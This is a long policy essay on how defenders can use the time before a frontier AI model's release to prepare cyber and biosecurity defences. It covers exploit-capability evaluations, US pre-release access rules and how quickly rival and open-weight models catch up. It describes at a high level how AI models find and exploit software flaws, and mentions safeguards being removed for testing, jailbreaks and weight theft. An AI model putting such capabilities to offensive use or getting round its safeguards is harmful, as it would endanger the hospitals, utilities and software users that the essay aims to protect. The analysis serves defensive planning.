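# Using the time before an AI model's release to prepare cyber and biosecurity defences

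## What lead time before an AI release is and which defences it could serve

Lead time is the time between defenders' first access to an AI model, or first warning of it, and its wider release. On 7 April 2026, for example, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The company did not release the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it instead gave the model to a group of technology firms, a bank, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair flaws before comparable models spread.

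Mythos Preview was a frontier model, one of the most capable general AI models of its time. Trusted partners received it under defender-first access, the practice of letting vetted defenders use a model earlier than everyone else or with fewer restrictions. The US government has since set up its own channel, under Executive Order 14409, for seeing frontier models before release. The value of these arrangements depends on how much work defenders can finish before the head start ends, and that amount differs greatly between a web browser, a hospital and a vaccine.

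### How one model serves both sides

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use. An exploit is a working method of attack that uses it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes the two because finding a vulnerability and developing an exploit for it are separate skills, and an attacker needs both.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's own team searched for flaws. The team put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might lie and ran the program to test the guess. It either found nothing or produced a report with steps to reproduce the flaw and a demonstration attack. Another copy of the model then checked whether the report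 was real and important. The software's maker can use such a report to fix the flaw, but it would also give criminals most of what they need for an attack.

Mythos Preview's skill at exploiting software flaws came from general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, according to Carlini and colleagues; Anthropic did not train it specifically for this. The same gains made the model better at repairing flaws. Carlini and colleagues tested it on flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already fixed. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times, though in a test set-up that lacked some of the browser's real protections. A developer could not simply remove this skill and leave the rest for defenders, because a working exploit also proves that a flaw is real. Epoch AI attributes the model's low rate of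 false alarms partly to its ability to write exploits.

A patch is a software change that removes a vulnerability, and it protects a system only once someone installs it there. Before anyone writes a patch, someone has to triage the reported flaw, which means checking whether it is real, how severe it is and whether the software's maker already knows about it. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers use before a fix exists, though Anthropic uses the term more loosely for any flaw the maker had not known about.

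People who find software flaws usually follow coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the maker privately and publish the details after an agreed period, commonly 90 days. A disclosed flaw generally receives a public identifier, called a CVE. CERT/CC, a long-standing coordinator of such reports, defines the practice as a process for reducing the adversary's advantage while the flaw is being repaired. The agreed period is getting shorter. For flaws reported from January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of 30 days for the most serious and 45 for the rest. Arghire (2026) reports in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* that Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, will move to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028.

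### Why biology has no patch

AI models may also help people who want to start an outbreak. Defenders can patch software, but as the security technologist Bruce Schneier and a biologist co-author point out in *When Biology Becomes Software* (Schneier on Security, 2019), nobody can patch an organism after its release, or the people, animals and crops susceptible to it. The nearest equivalent is a medical countermeasure, meaning a vaccine, drug or diagnostic test. Unlike a software patch, which a company can copy for almost nothing once it is written, a vaccine has to be developed, tested in trials, manufactured and then given to each person individually.

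Publishing a software flaw pressures the maker to fix it, but publishing a biological weakness may only inform attackers, because the countermeasure may not exist and may never exist, as Millett (2024) points out in *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability*. Synthesis screening, in which DNA makers check orders and customers, is a partial exception. The screening tools are mostly software, and a limited number of commercial suppliers do most of the synthesis, so an update has to reach few places. Millett is still wary of using software's disclosure deadlines for screening flaws, because some may have no patch, or none that anyone can write in the usual time.

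Benjamin Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026) argue in *The time window before biological AI spreads* that thirty days, the maximum period of early access in the US order, is useful for a software release but "a poor proxy for biological readiness". They would end the waiting period when there is proof of finished work, such as an updated screening protocol, a validated diagnostic test or a completed public-health exercise. They think a pause is worth having only if people use it to fix something. That seems right, and it applies to software too.

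### Three kinds of notice

People use the word "notice" for three quite different things, and each lets a recipient do different work.

The least informative kind of lead time gives defenders only a release date and a description of the model, such as that it has strong hacking skills and will come out in six weeks. Defenders can't repair specific flaws with this information, but they can prepare in many other ways. Carlini and colleagues give advice to defenders who had no access to Mythos Preview, and nearly all of it applies here. They suggest installing updates faster, practising finding flaws with models already on sale, deciding who would repair old software that its maker no longer supports, and preparing response teams for more incidents. A health agency can likewise buy protective equipment based on a description alone.

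Access to the model lets a recipient search for unknown flaws in code that perhaps only the recipient has, and then test whether a repair works. This is most useful to organisations that write their own software and employ people who can judge the results. A hospital could use the model to probe its own network, but it runs mostly software bought from vendors, which it usually cannot rewrite. A DNA maker could test whether its screening tool fails to catch the model's designs.

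A list of the flaws a model has found saves the recipient from having to search for them. For each finding, Anthropic records the project's name, the location in the code, a description, steps to reproduce the flaw and severity ratings, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). A maintainer who receives this can start checking and repairing the same day. An operator with the same entry could not write the patch, but could switch off the affected feature or take the machine off the internet. Such a list would also do the most harm if it leaked, so finders normally send each entry only to the people who maintain the software. Until it has told them, Anthropic publishes only the date and a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint that will let the company prove later that it held the finding but gives nobody anything to act on in the meantime.

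### Usable lead time

The announced lead time can be longer or shorter than the time that counts. Usable lead time, written L here, is a difference between two dates:

L = T(attackers have a comparable capability) − T(defenders can start)

Suppose a developer gives partners a model 60 days before general release. If the released version reliably refuses to help with attacks, attackers gain little on day 60, so the lead time, L, is longer than 60 days. If a rival publishes an equally capable open-weight model on day 40, L is only 40 days. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so its developer cannot withdraw access afterwards.

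The start of the lead time also depends on the kind of notice a defence needs. Stockpiling masks can begin from a description of the model, but repairing code has to wait for the model or a list of flaws in the code.

A cyber defence is ready in time only if

access + finding + triage + repair + installation ≤ L

where access means the days a partner spends on agreements, accounts and a secure set-up once the offer arrives. Here is an example with invented round numbers. L is 100 days, and a software company finds and repairs a flaw in a component that both a web browser and a hospital's record system contain. The browser updates itself. The hospital has to test the patch and schedule downtime.

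| Step | Browser (days) | Hospital (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 10 | 10 |
| Finding | 10 | 10 |
| Triage | 15 | 15 |
| Repair | 30 | 30 |
| Installation | 5 | 45 |
| Total | 70 | 110 |

The browser is safe with 30 days to spare, but the hospital is ten days late. A better model that halved the search to five days would still leave the hospital five days late. Cutting ten days from installation would be just enough to protect it on time.

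The inequality describes a single flaw, but a model may find thousands, so a team that fixes the first in time may never reach the last. It also assumes that attackers do nothing until L runs out, when a published patch can let them attack earlier. In *Policy and Disclosure*, written for Project Zero, Silvanovich (2026) argues that attackers with language models can now work out a flaw from its patch so fast that it is reasonable, though imperfect, to assume no gap between patch and attack. In the example, the patch comes out on day 65. If attackers can work out the flaw from the patch with the models they already have, which is easier than finding it from nothing, the hospital is exposed for 45 days instead of ten.

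### Where the idea came from

This thinking predates Mythos Preview. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argued that, besides restricting what AI systems can do, society needs to adapt to the capabilities that arrive anyway. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, a Federation of American Scientists proposal to Congress from the same period, was based on the premise that defenders need time to coordinate and develop countermeasures before a dangerous capability becomes public. In 2025 a group of researchers set out a scheme called "differential access", in which developers control who gets a model's cyber capabilities so that defenders gain an advantage.

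That year, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner made the fullest case for having such a period, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She was answering a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models out of malicious hands by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards. Toner accepts the danger but rejects indefinite denial of access as the remedy. Training the best model of the day gets more expensive every year, but reaching any fixed level of ability gets rapidly cheaper, and a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a gaming chip a couple of years later. A novice who wants to attack a power grid needs only a fixed level of ability, however capable the best models become. Denying access would therefore mean watching more and more people, with less and less success. She compares this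 to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until anyone with a large enough plot of land came under suspicion.

The remaining lead time is the interval between the first model with a given ability and the general spread of that ability. Toner calls this an adaptation buffer, a limited period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. For cybersecurity, she suggests teaching infrastructure operators about the coming threats, building the newest models into widely used defensive software, and planning for recovery after large attacks. For biosecurity, she lists DNA synthesis screening, vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens, stocks of protective equipment, and better disease detection. Much of this work needs no AI. She also names two ways to lengthen the buffer, each of which changes one of the two dates in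 the formula for L. Limited restrictions on the spread of models make the attackers' date later, and better forecasting of dangerous abilities makes the defenders' date earlier. She thought the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun when she wrote.

Toner says she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity and offers her lists as sketches. She acknowledges that the buffer could be too short, for instance if a new technique suddenly made already widespread models much better at hacking, or if infrastructure operators proved very hard to reform. Her argument covers only misuse by people, and she is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

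### Hopes and doubts

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to win in the long run. Their precedent is the fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program random input until it crashes. When fuzzers first came into large-scale use, some people feared that they would help attackers. They did, but they are now a standard part of defence. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to follow the same course as developers learn to catch flaws before code ships. They worry about the transition, which they call "fraught", and Anthropic intends early access to cover that period. The company is describing its own product and policy.

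In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan draw a different lesson from the history of fuzzers. These tools were free to everyone, yet defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders had deeper access to the systems being tested. Holding models back gives defenders a few months at most, they argue, since open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months. They consider Project Glasswing important but insufficient, because the weakest systems belong to schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies that lack the capacity to defend themselves. Spending on those defences helps regardless of who has which model. They concede that testing before release, done well, could give defenders more time to prepare. The Stimson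 Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) raises a related concern that the effort to keep models from bad actors may draw money and political attention away from upgrading weak infrastructure.

It is also uncertain whether the flaws were found because of early access to this particular model. Epoch AI notes that the start-up AISLE got small open models to recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased. It also notes that Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so spending may explain part of the surge in discoveries. In curl, which had been heavily audited and already scanned by other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. But curl is close to the hardest possible test, because most software has had far less scrutiny.

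The sceptics' best evidence is that few reported vulnerabilities are known to have been patched. According to Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard, the company had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in open-source software by 2 November 2026 and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight. Some of those reports were recent, and maintainers may have fixed other flaws without telling anyone. Still, with so many reports outstanding, a model that finds flaws faster mostly adds to the backlog.

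## Government access to AI models before release in the United States

Developers can give the US government access to a frontier model before its public release in two ways. They can give the model to CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the Commerce Department. Since June 2026 they can also offer it under Section 3 of Executive Order 14409. Both routes are formally voluntary. Unlike CAISI's agreements, the order also covers which outside defenders get the model next.

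### What Section 3 provides

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, which defends civilian federal networks, had 60 days to create a test for dangerous models and a framework for early access to them.

A model becomes a covered frontier model if it passes a threshold on a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the NSA sets the threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials. Agencies may share their assessments with developers, and a developer can ask whether a model still under development would qualify.

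A developer whose model qualifies can give the government access for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". If a developer plans to give partners a model on 1 March and release it to the public on 1 April, the government could have access from 30 January. Some accounts instead describe the period as a month before public release, including 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The order sets no minimum length for government access and no length for partner access. It is also unclear which date to count from if a developer releases a model straight to the public.

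This sequence can leave outside defenders with less time. In the earlier example, a browser maker needed 70 of the 100 days before attackers caught up. If the government has the model to itself for the first 30 days, the browser maker is left with exactly 70 and no margin. The loss would be smaller if federal agencies passed on the flaws they found during their month. Postponing the public release by 30 days would restore the lost time only if no rival caught up first.

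Trump signed a version with 30 days of government access, a compromise between the 90 days in a May draft and the 14 that some in the industry wanted. A longer period would have given agencies more time to search their own systems, but if the 90 days had also come before partner access, the browser maker would have had ten days left.

The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, to "promote secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure. The order sets no criteria for choosing them. Another section, on upgrading American systems, directs CISA to help agencies, state and local authorities and infrastructure operators get cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate". Its examples are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so a utility that was refused as a partner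 could not use it to challenge the refusal.

The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, not biological ones, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. Agencies would probably still see most of the best general models, since these tend to be strong in both areas. But the stated purpose of choosing partners is cybersecurity, so a DNA synthesis company or a vaccine laboratory would have no obvious grounds for being chosen.

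The last part of Section 3 rules out reading the section as authority for "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Just Security, a legal commentary site, points out that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without an existing or new statute, and the order relies on none. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that the order rejects licensing, yet a government benchmark for identifying when a model has become dangerous is what a workable licensing system would need.

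### What CAISI's testers learn and whom they can tell

CAISI's arrangements are older. It made its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased, as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* records. (NIST, the federal standards institute, houses CAISI.)

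Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. This matters because testers learn little about whether a model can write an exploit if it refuses to, and an attacker may find a way round the refusal. The agreements allow testing in classified settings. They also cover national security risks in general, so they could extend to biological risks, unlike the order's threshold.

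If a government tester finds that a model can break into a common type of hospital server, the obvious people to tell are the developer, since the agreements are meant to drive "voluntary product improvements", and colleagues elsewhere in government, through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes. NIST doesn't mention a way to pass the finding on to the hospital or the company that makes the server. Access under the executive order also comes with confidentiality and nondisclosure conditions, which protect the developer's trade secrets and keep attackers from learning about the model. Officials will have to work out which findings they may share despite these conditions, preferably before the 30 days start. A general warning should be easier to clear than a list of flaws. The order also sets up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which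 could be used to pass findings to hospitals and server makers.

Britain's AI Security Institute works in much the same way as CAISI. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes three years of testing frontier models in partnership with industry, and the institute is not seeking to impose requirements on developers. Some of those tests take place before release, by agreement with the company. The EU AI Office has the legal power to demand access to a model in order to evaluate it, but developers generally send it documents and don't routinely provide the model before release. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a computing threshold. Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice also send a safety report by about the time the model goes on the European market.

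### CISA's two-month wait for Mythos Preview

The first real test of government access came before the order existed. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it was already briefing CISA and the Commerce Department on the model's risks and benefits, a company official told Axios in *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). By 19 April the NSA was using the model, according to Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), even though the Defense Department, which oversees the NSA, had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and had moved in February to stop using its products.

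CISA was briefed on the model but did not have access to it at first. Two sources in *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) said the agency was not among the organisations testing the model, although other agencies had it. *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 17 June that CISA had gained access about a week earlier, roughly nine weeks after the launch, but still lacked clear guidance from the White House.

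Nobody has publicly explained the delay. Washington Technology's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026) describes talks among officials about having CISA coordinate Mythos scans across federal agencies. But CISA was poorly equipped for that role. It had lost about a third of its workforce since the start of 2025, and the president's proposed budget would have cut up to 766 more jobs, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). The same report mentions signs of a reversal, as the acting director had told staff that the agency planned to hire.

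No one has published an estimate of how far the nine weeks without the model set back CISA's work. With only a briefing, CISA could warn operators but could not search federal code for unknown flaws. Once it had the model, its Attack Surface Evaluation team, which tests other agencies' defences, began scanning government software and found a "large number" of vulnerabilities, according to an anonymous source whose account CPO Magazine relayed. If that is right, with earlier access CISA could have started repairing at least some of those flaws in April. The NSA may have found some of them first, but there is no public evidence that it shared them.

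The delay also used up nearly all of CISA's head start over the public. People outside government were using Claude Fable 5 by 12 June, a couple of days after CISA received Mythos Preview. Brennan Center (2026) describes Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model. Fable 5 may refuse requests that Mythos Preview would carry out, so it may be less useful to an attacker. By then, a browser maker in Anthropic's partner programme had been working for two months.

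The new order would not necessarily have prevented this. It provides for access by "the Federal Government", which already had access in April through the NSA. A developer could fully meet the 30-day offer by giving its model to an intelligence agency while CISA, which advises hospitals and utilities, waited. Someone in the White House would have to decide which agencies receive each model and on what terms, and CISA would need enough staff to use the models.

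### A framework that nobody outside can read

Those decisions may be in the framework that the order called for. The White House met the 1 August deadline but would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). On 4 August the National Cyber Director's office went through it with representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. 高 reports that only companies that attended received the details, and that those present were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle them. The National Cyber Director and the Treasury and Commerce secretaries were leading the work jointly.

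The framework exempts open-weight models, according to three people familiar with it who are cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Advance notice would be most valuable for these models because nobody can recall them once they are released. The exemption does little harm as long as open models stay well behind the best closed ones, as they did in August according to Dahlkamp and colleagues. If an open model caught up, defenders could learn of it on the same day as attackers.

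There are reasonable arguments for keeping the benchmark secret, but they do not apply to the rest of the framework. Attackers would learn from a published test which skills the NSA considers most dangerous, and perhaps which kinds of system it worries about. Developers could also train a model to score just under the threshold. But an attacker gains little from knowing which agency receives a model first, how a hospital applies to become a partner or how long a review usually takes.

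Defenders, however, lose time when they don't know these things. A water utility that knew the criteria could sign the agreements, set up a secure machine and train a couple of people before the next model arrived. Without them, it has to start when the offer comes, if one does, and the access step in the earlier inequality takes longer. Publishing the procedure would therefore give some defenders extra days without the developer losing anything.

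Most of the published objections are about power. Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House before the August meeting to ask what standards it used. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that by September a coalition of groups from the left and right was calling for the framework to be published. Stan objects that the companies that have read the rules are the big ones, while open-source developers were largely absent from the preview. Unlike its larger competitors, a small firm building a powerful closed model would have to guess what the government expects.

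Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, is more worried about favouritism in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). He gives a hypothetical case in which the administration secretly names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out its Democratic counterpart. No evidence suggests that this has happened, but outsiders could not tell if it had. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner listed further unknowns in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) for the legal site Lawfare. One is whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's institute could lose its early access to American models.

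### How voluntary the system is

Events in June gave reason to doubt that the process was voluntary in practice. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic had to withdraw them from public use. OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it released the model on 26 June only to a small group of trusted partners whose names it had shared with the government. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) notes that OpenAI said it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default". The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, according to a report cited by the Center for American Progress.

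Critics on both sides of American politics concluded that the programme was in effect compulsory. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, on the day OpenAI announced its limited launch, called it a de facto system of involuntary preapproval. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University whom 高 quotes, describes it as soft compliance, in which a company cannot really refuse once the White House decides that its model is a security risk. Conner concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The objection is to the lack of public rules and of any check by Congress or the courts.

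The government's request over GPT-5.6 created about 12 days in which partners had the model and the public did not. Software makers and infrastructure operators can work on defences during this partner stage, for which the order sets no length. Partners had little reason to prepare for it because OpenAI had been planning an open launch. A software company could probably find flaws in 12 days and repair a few urgent ones, but finding, triage and repair took 55 days in the earlier example.

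An informal request is also hard to plan around. If a bank knew that partners would always get, say, 45 days, it could schedule staff and maintenance for that period. When the period depends on a negotiation between a company and the White House, nobody can tell the bank on the first day whether it has one week or six.

### Proposals and agreements since October

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (9 October 2026), Mingyan Liu proposes two changes to the order. The first concerns the NSA, whose director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Liu would have the Defense Department bring in federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers.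 Government agencies would still make the final decision.

Liu acknowledges that an extra assessor takes time, but considers this manageable because these centres already work under defence contracts. Those contracts may keep the expense and paperwork manageable, but if the assessment took ten of the government's 30 days, agencies would have only 20 left to scan their own systems. It would therefore be better to finish the assessment while the model is still in training.

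Liu's second proposal is for NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. This looks more useful than the first proposal for increasing lead time. Publishing the criteria would reveal nothing about the benchmark, and the water utility could start preparing straight away.

The administration has meanwhile focused on a separate agreement. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball describes it in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* as a four-point plan built on internal controls and independent audits. The agreement has no enforcement mechanism. On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It is to consult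 critical infrastructure providers, among others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology. The period ends in mid-February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports two decisions that bear on early warning. The president's science advisers will write a report on AI risks that covers biosecurity as well as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, which gives biology official attention that Section 3 doesn't. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build a system through which AI companies warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). Officials could learn from these warnings that attackers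 had obtained a capability sooner than planned. Participants did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

On 3 December the task force and company leaders set deadlines for four goals of the September agreement (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The companies are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Control standards and board reviews have January deadlines (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). Auditors may make the models safer, but none of these three steps gives defenders earlier access to a model or a list of its flaws.

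Proposals in Congress would go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which Hashim regards as a formal version of what the administration already does. The draft SAFE AI Act, which has sponsors from both parties, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies' own staff use them. The government could then see models weeks or months earlier compared with Section 3, though officials would still need permission to tell anyone else what they saw. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law.

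## How long it takes for rivals and attackers to catch up

However early officials or trusted partners receive a model, their usable lead time lasts only until attackers have a comparable one. The developer may release the model to everyone. A rival may release one that is just as good, or someone may publish an open-weight equivalent. A thief may copy the model's weights, another word for its parameters. Finally, people may get past the safeguards of a model that the public can already use. Only the earliest of these events counts:

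T(attackers have a comparable capability) = min(T(unprotected release), T(rival), T(open weights), T(theft), T(safeguards fail))

It also matters which event comes first. While a model stays closed, its developer can still ban users and tighten safeguards. A thief would be as free of those controls as someone who had downloaded an open model, and would have a strong reason to keep the theft secret. Defenders might then keep planning as if they still had a lead.

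### Mythos Preview's lead in April 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a small target system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

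AISI had also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over from an initial foothold requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs, and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. But nobody was defending the network, and the test did not penalise the model for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

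*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested a narrower and harder skill, which was turning known flaws into working attacks. It used 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, a model received the faulty code and the patch, and had 300 turns to build the most powerful attack it could. Automatic checks recorded which of 16 capabilities the model demonstrated, from running the faulty line to making V8 run any code the attacker likes. Mythos Preview achieved the most powerful of these, running any code, on 18 flaws. Of eight publicly available models, only OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so, on one flaw and with the help of OpenAI's own coding tool.

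CAISI ran its own version of this test and scored each model by the share of capabilities it reached. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives 57.2% for Mythos Preview, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8. CAISI had the outer layer of safeguards switched off for all three, so the gap mostly reflects ability. Anthropic supported ExploitBench's development, but automatic checks and the government rerun leave little room for favouritism. On CAISI's other hacking test, a set of 285 capture-the-flag challenges, GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview by 70.5% to 65.6%. Mythos Preview's clearest lead was therefore in turning a known flaw into a working attack on well-protected software.

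Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber tests into one index and estimated that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. It put GPT-5.5 about three months ahead.

### When other models reached similar scores

The table shows the main models that followed. Z.ai's GLM and Moonshot AI's Kimi are Chinese open-weight models. "Full attack" means completing all 32 steps on AISI's simulated network.

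| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | Trusted partners | Full attack in 3 of 10 runs, or 6 of 10 for a newer version; ExploitBench 57.2% |
| April | GPT-5.5 | Public | Full attack in 3 of 10 runs; ExploitBench 40.7% |
| 28 May | Claude Opus 4.8 | Public | ExploitBench 38.1% |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | Public, with strong cyber safeguards; withdrawn on 12 June and later restored | Same underlying model as Mythos 5, which equals or slightly exceeds Mythos Preview |
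| 16 June | GLM-5.2 | Anyone (open weights) | 11 of 32 steps on average; ExploitBench 21.4% |
| 16 July | Kimi K3 | Public; open weights due by 27 July | Full attack in 1 of 10 runs; ExploitBench 32% |
| By 12 August | Four closed models | Public | Full attack, in 6 and 7 of 10 runs for the best two |
| 14 August | GLM-5.3 | Selected partners; open weights two weeks later | Behind only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench, in Z.ai's own tests |

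GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as Mythos Preview and finished 3 of 10 runs on AISI's simulated network. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that an early version of Mythos Preview had the same score, while a newer version finished 6 of 10 runs and also completed a second simulated attack that no model had solved before. Epoch AI identifies the newer version as the one partners received, so GPT-5.5 had caught up with a version that defenders were no longer using.

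UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) records that public closed models had reached the stronger version's score by mid-August at the latest. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, had not, but it had partly caught up at attacking neglected office networks. It completed the simulated attack once, which suggests that anyone with the weights could direct it against a small, undefended network. It was still far behind at attacking a hardened browser, where it never gained full control with any of the 41 flaws, while the best models did so with 20 on average.

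Analysts disagree about whether GLM-5.3 closed the remaining gap. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks it did "by all measures" (*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, 2026). Z.ai reported that it scored 84.5% on a test called CyberGym, above Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). That result is weak evidence, because a model passes CyberGym by making a program crash, and Epoch AI suspects that the best models are already close to the maximum score. On Epoch AI's index, GLM-5.3 is level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Six to seven months before August is January or February, before Mythos Preview launched. GLM-5.3 probably came close to Mythos Preview on some tasks without equalling it overall.

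Fable 5 was released 63 days after Mythos Preview was announced, and GLM-5.3's weights were published about 143 days after the announcement. In the invented example from the start, a browser maker needed 70 days and a hospital 110. If Fable 5's safeguards gave no protection, neither would have finished in time. If the safeguards held, and GLM-5.3 counts as comparable, both would have finished in time, the hospital by about a month. Anthropic's launch partners had a little longer, since they were already using the model in March, as Mosk (2026) notes in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*

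### Whether smaller models could already find the same flaws

These dates matter less if attackers never needed a model like Mythos Preview. The best-known evidence for that view is AISLE's test, in which small open models were given code already picked out as faulty. Attackers have a much harder task because they have to search a whole program, which may run to millions of lines.

*Will It Mythos?* (2026), on the blog *I've done some things*, sets out a better test. The programmer who wrote it suspects that Anthropic held Mythos back because it was expensive to run. He collected nine flaws that Mythos had found and restored the code to its state before they were fixed. Several models could identify all nine when he told them where to look and what to look for. Because a test with such directions hardly distinguishes one model from another, his benchmark makes the models search without them.

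Even a blind search of this kind favours Mythos, because the collection contains only flaws that Mythos found. Tests that give the model directions are biased against Mythos. They may also overrate a model that calls everything vulnerable, unless the tester includes repaired code and counts the false alarms. A fair comparison would give each model the same budget and the same unexamined programs, and then have people check everything it reported.

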